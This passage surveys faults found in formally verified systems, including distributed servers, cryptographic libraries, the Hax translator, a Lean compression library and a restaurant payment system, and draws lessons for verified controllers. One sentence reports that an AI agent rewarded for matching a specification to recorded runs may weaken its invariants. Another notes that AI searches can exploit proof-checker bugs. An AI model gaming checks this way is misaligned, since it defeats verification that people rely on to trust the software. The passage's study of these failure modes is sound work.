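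A strong specification can still describe the wrong behaviour, and Silva and colleagues found one that did. Their definition also does not suit most safety specifications for controllers, which deliberately leave choices open. The corridor robot's model counts as weak because it allows any speed from 0 to V when there is room, yet all of those speeds are safe. For a controller, one can instead check that the specification excludes a few programs that should fail, such as one that never brakes or one that never moves.

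People should also run such tests on specifications that AI agents write. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent rewarded for making a specification match recorded runs may do so by weakening the invariants.

### Three verified distributed systems

Besides IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues studied Verdi and Chapar, two other systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 faults in more than eight months of reviewing the code and testing it under difficult conditions. Two were in specifications, including the one in IronFleet, and three were in the verification tools. The other 11 were in what they call the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system.

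Several of the 11 faults came from simple misunderstandings of the operating system. Verdi's server crashed when it received only part of a client's request, because its code relied on every request arriving in one piece. It also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar was designed for a reliable network but used a protocol that can drop or repeat messages. When a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one.

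One fault appeared in a function that Coq had generated from proved code. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing all the missing requests. The proof was correct, but it did not bound the function's memory use.

The faults in the tools were potentially more serious. IronFleet's build program searched the verifier's output for a message about errors and stopped reading when it found one. If the solver had crashed, the verifier reported no errors in the first message and mentioned the crash only in the next, so the build program treated any code as verified, even code that asserted a false statement. Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because the solver supplied with IronFleet mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files and crashed every time.

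Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified systems' implementations of distributed protocols, despite looking specifically for them. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol faults in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the fault counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the absence of protocol faults is good evidence that the proofs are effective, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

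### Thirteen faults in cryptographic libraries

In 2026 a public dispute arose over libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and so benefits from such findings, but it publishes the faulty lines, and others can check them.

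Nine of the faults were in code without proofs. One involved the order in which different processors store bytes and caused decryption failures in Signal's messaging protocol. Another was a 32-bit counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The software then reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* explains three of them, all in ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys designed to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do the rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for a different step that divides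 by 3,329. With d = 10 and x = 1, it gave 4 instead of 3.

The running code used the correct formula, so it could not satisfy the wrong one in the definition, and anyone who tried to complete the proof would have discovered the error. The error survived because the build accepted that part of the proof without checking it. Symbolic Software's post is therefore wrong to argue that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The post also claims that the two formulas differ on every input, but with d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of 2,048.

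In the second case, the specification of encryption added two polynomials in incompatible representations, whereas the code converted one of them first. The third was a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. Someone had apparently copied it from a function that does produce single bits. By default, the build skipped the proofs of modules that take a long time to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that checked them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

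Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports a wrong specification of multiplication in the code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. The proofs for Intel's vector instructions assumed this specification, so they relied on a false statement.

Three of the four faults were therefore wrong specifications, and the other was a false lemma that nobody had checked. None of them involved a sound proof failing, but they show that a user who reads "verified" in the documentation needs to know whether a machine has checked the proof.

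In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's co-founder Bhargavan (2026) replied on 12 February to the first findings, writing that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that two of the reported faults lay outside it. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults the same day, so the reply does not address them. Bhargavan also writes that the team accepts a change only after all the code passes verification, which conflicts with the build settings that Symbolic Software found. In *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post openly hostile to Cryspen, the blog flyingpenguin quotes Bhargavan's later comment to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

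Bhargavan's broader argument is based on HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, the team twice found errors in the library's specifications. More often, users found errors in the roughly 1,800 lines of unproved C code that support the verified part. Bhargavan concludes that proofs let reviewers concentrate on the small amount of unproved code, which is a fair reading of that record.

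Kobeissi also examined AWS's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

### Faults in translation: Hax

Cryspen proves properties of its newer code with Hax, a tool that translates Rust programs into F\*, a language for verified programming. The proofs are about the translation, so they apply to the Rust program only if the two behave alike. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi shows several ways the two can differ, using five example programs that pass ordinary tests.

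In one example explained in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, the Rust code sets a bit that it should clear, and the programmer then adds an assumption that the bit is clear. Rust ignores the assumption when the program runs, but F\* treats it as true. Because the assumption contradicts what the code does, F\* can prove anything about the rest of the function.

In another example, a calculation whose result is too large stops the program in the translation, as it does in Rust's debug mode. In the faster mode that people deploy, the number wraps round and the program continues with a wrong value. A third example is the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a number by fixed amounts. Hax's library specifies only that rotation returns a number, not which one, so F\* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15.

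Kobeissi wrote these programs to expose the gaps rather than taking them from deployed code. F\* fully verified three of the five but failed on the other two because of an unrelated limitation of its solver. Kobeissi also confirms that Hax works as intended on simple arithmetic and loops with fixed limits. A reviewer can search for false assumptions, but the difference in arithmetic is harder to notice because nothing in the program's text indicates it.

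### A verified compression program

The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a large test of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents translated into Lean and proved correct. In April 2026, the post's author removed all theorems and documentation from the code and asked a Claude agent to find faults. He did not tell the agent that the code had a proof, in case this made it give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software a stream of altered inputs, for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs.

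The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It uses the size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum exceeds the largest 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may copy in far more data than that, overwriting other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

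The lack of memory errors in 105 million fuzzing runs of lean-zip is due in large part to Lean's type system, which prevents most such errors whether or not a program has a correctness proof. A fuzzer that checks for crashes would also miss wrong results. The main theorem covers results by guaranteeing that, for any data under 1 gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. By itself, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that leaves its input unchanged, so lean-zip needs its further proofs about the compression format.

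Lean's developers have since fixed faults in proof checking as well. According to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. The disproof, which Kumar produced with the help of AI, exploited an error in Lean's kernel. The developers submitted a fix within an hour of the formal report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, which made Lean display a short, invalid proof as checked. Such bugs matter most when an AI searches through thousands of attempts for anything the checker accepts.

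### A payment system in daily use

A system can show where formal models leave gaps even without a full proof. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, used a model checker to audit the payment software of a restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. The register cannot communicate directly with the terminal, so it polls the payment company for updates every two seconds.

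The model checker explored every state of the model and found no error in the core protocol under ordinary conditions, including lost messages and a customer tapping a card just as the staff cancel. Dubray then added more failures one at a time. The audit found seven gaps, all in the code that handles failures. Most occurred because the software abandoned a payment that might still go through and left no record for the recovery process to find.

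The most serious gap required no equipment failure. If staff cancel a sale while the request to create the payment is still in transit, there is no payment to cancel yet. The request then arrives, and the customer can still pay. If they do, the payment company charges the card, but the register shows the sale as cancelled and no process checks for the missing money. A robot's stop command could fail in the same way if a drive command sent earlier arrived after it and the robot obeyed the drive command.

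The model checker did not detect one fault. If the register repeats a request, the payment company replies with an error message that includes the number of the existing payment. The register's software looked for that number in the wrong place, and so did the simulator that Dubray used for testing, because the same people and AI models had written both. A single request to the payment company's test service exposed the mistake, which had made a recovery procedure unreachable.

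Dubray owns the restaurant and invented the programming pattern that the software uses. Claude models wrote the software, the audit and the repairs. This weakens the study, though most of its findings are unfavourable to Dubray's own work. When Dubray checked the repaired version, the model checker found a new error in the repair.

### Verified systems in service

The seL4 kernel, the verified system with the longest record, has also flown in aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested it in the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The programme's teams rebuilt software for a quadcopter and for the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter, and used seL4 to separate critical programs from the rest. Professional attackers who started with control of one isolated part of the helicopter's computer could not break out of it or disrupt the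 flight.

This was a demanding test of isolation, which every override depends on if the untrusted controller runs on the same computer. It did not test whether a proved control law keeps an aircraft away from obstacles. There is much less evidence on complete control loops, and most of it comes from short experiments such as VeriPhy's runs with a small robot.

### What carries over to controllers

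Sorted by place, the faults in the software that carried proofs are:

| Software | Proved code | Specifications and unchecked proofs | Tools and runtime | Unproved code around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 11 faults in the first row include Verdi's stack overflow, which occurred in proved code, but the proof did not cover memory use. None of these numbers is a failure rate, because the investigators did not choose the systems at random, looked hardest where they expected faults, and did not measure how long the software had run without trouble.

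Faults in verified control software probably also cluster where the proof relies on unverified assumptions, because a controller depends on similar assumptions. A driver that assumes a sensor's message always arrives in one piece has the same fault as Verdi's server. Other faults matter less for controllers, such as the three of the 11 in the distributed systems that involved saving data to disk and recovering it after a crash, which a simple control loop may never do.

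Nine of the 11 faults made servers crash or hang. A crash can do more harm in a robot than in a replicated service. The service can often continue on its other servers, but a robot whose control program crashes may keep carrying out its last command.

Unlike a compression program, a controller also depends on a model of the plant. Errors in that model may well outnumber faults of the kinds in the table, but nobody has collected the data needed to check.

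Fonseca and colleagues' testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 faults they found, although it tests only what surrounds the proved code. A team with a verified controller could run similar tests by sending partial, repeated and late messages to its sensor driver, and by stopping the control program while the motors are running.
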